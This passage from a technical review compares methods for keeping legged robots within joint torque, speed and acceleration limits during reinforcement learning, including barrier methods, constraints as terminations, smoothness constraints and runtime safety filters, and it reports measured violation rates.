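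The engineers enforced the constraints with a version of IPO's logarithmic barrier that also works for a policy that violates them. Whenever a cost exceeds its limit, the algorithm sets a temporary limit slightly above the current cost. As the barrier pushes the cost down, the algorithm lowers the temporary limit until it reaches the real one. In simulation, policies for six four-legged robots and one two-legged robot met all their limits. Between robots, the engineers had to retune only one reward coefficient, although they also adjusted some limits to each robot's size and shape.

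Two of the four-legged robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah, then walked over slopes, stairs, leaves and loose planks. In about 25 minutes of outdoor data from Raibo, Kim and colleagues found average costs of 0.007 for joint angle, 0.001 for joint speed and 0.002 for torque, all far below 0.025. This is stronger evidence than the simulated results, particularly because the robot runs a second network that was trained, without constraints, to imitate the constrained policy. The constrained policy uses information available only in the simulator, such as ground friction. The data do not cover body contact or foot slippage, which the robot's sensors cannot measure directly.

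Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues (2024), in *CaT*, use a simpler method called constraints as terminations. When the simulated robot breaks a limit, it loses part of all its future reward, as if the episode had ended with some probability δ. For a violation of size c, this probability is

δ = p × min(1, c/c_max),

where c_max is a running estimate of the largest recent violation. If several limits are broken, the largest δ applies. For collisions and hard footfalls, p is 1. For the other limits, it rises from 0.05 to 0.25 during training, so that the robot can make mistakes early on and learn to recover. Setting p to 1 for every limit stopped the robot from learning to walk at all.

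The method resembles a fixed penalty, but it takes a share of future reward instead of a fixed amount, so rescaling the rewards does not change the best policy. It has no multiplier or explicit budget, so a designer who wants violations in at most 1% of steps has to find the right p by trial.

Chane-Sane and colleagues tested the policies on Solo-12, a light four-legged robot that should not apply more than 3 newton metres of torque at any joint. The robot attempted stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body, with ten attempts at each obstacle for each of four training runs. A version with a reward for following speed commands succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit at some joint 0.5% of the time. A version that treated speed tracking as another constraint succeeded in 90.6% of attempts, but exceeded the limit 1.7% of the time overall and 3.4% of the time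 on the platform. This was a laboratory test rather than a deployment, because the system needed external cameras to track the robot so that it could look up the surrounding terrain.

The torque figures for the two robots are not directly comparable because Kim and colleagues average over 12 joints, while Chane-Sane and colleagues count any moment when at least one joint is over the limit. Raibo's 0.002 could mean that some joint was over its limit up to 2.4% of the time, if no two joints were over at once.

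Panchal, Kleyko and colleagues (2026), in *Smoothness as a Constraint for Stable Humanoid Locomotion*, extend the termination method to the Unitree G1 humanoid robot. They limit joint torque, speed and acceleration, and how fast the commands change, with much tighter limits for the arms than for the legs. The acceleration limit, for example, is 20 radians per second squared in the upper body and 600 in the lower body, because the legs have to absorb shocks. The penalty starts at 70% of each limit, so the robot learns to stay some distance below the limits.

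In the reported tests on the physical robot, the upper body's commands changed 2.5 times less and its acceleration was 2.18 times lower than with a policy rewarded for smoothness. The same limits worked on several kinds of terrain without retuning. These ratios are good evidence of smoother motion, but they do not show how often the robot broke a limit. The limits come from the measured motion of an ordinary walking policy, not from an estimate of what would injure someone nearby.

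### Checks while the robot is running

A trained policy can meet its limits in simulation and still break them on hardware. *Safe Execution of RL Policies Via Acceleration-Based CBF-QP Constraint Enforcement* (2026) found that, without a safety filter, a learned policy exceeded a limit 3.14 times a second in simulation and 10.04 times a second on the real robot, mostly by commanding too much torque. The paper adds a filter that solves a small optimisation problem at each control step to keep the robot's commands within its limits. With the filter, violations disappeared in simulation, and only some joint-speed violations remained on the real robot.

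Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Whole-Body Constrained Learning for Legged Locomotion via Hierarchical Optimization*, likewise place a model-based controller between the policy and the motors of a six-legged robot. They tested the robot on snow-covered slopes and stairs. Engineers can add hard or soft constraints to this controller after training, whereas changing the budget of a CMDP policy usually requires retraining it. However, the controller needs an accurate model, which is easier to obtain for torque and joint speed than for the behaviour of a person walking in front of the robot.

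Nearly all these robots learned in simulation, but in *Gain Tuning Is Not What You Need* (2025), a physical four-legged robot learns under constraints. The method adjusts the reward weights during learning to keep the robot within its limits throughout. According to the paper, earlier constrained methods had yet to guarantee near-zero violations, especially during learning, and only two robots had previously learned to walk in the real world using simple rewards. One had six legs, which made it hard to tip over, and the other had a separate policy for getting up after a fall.
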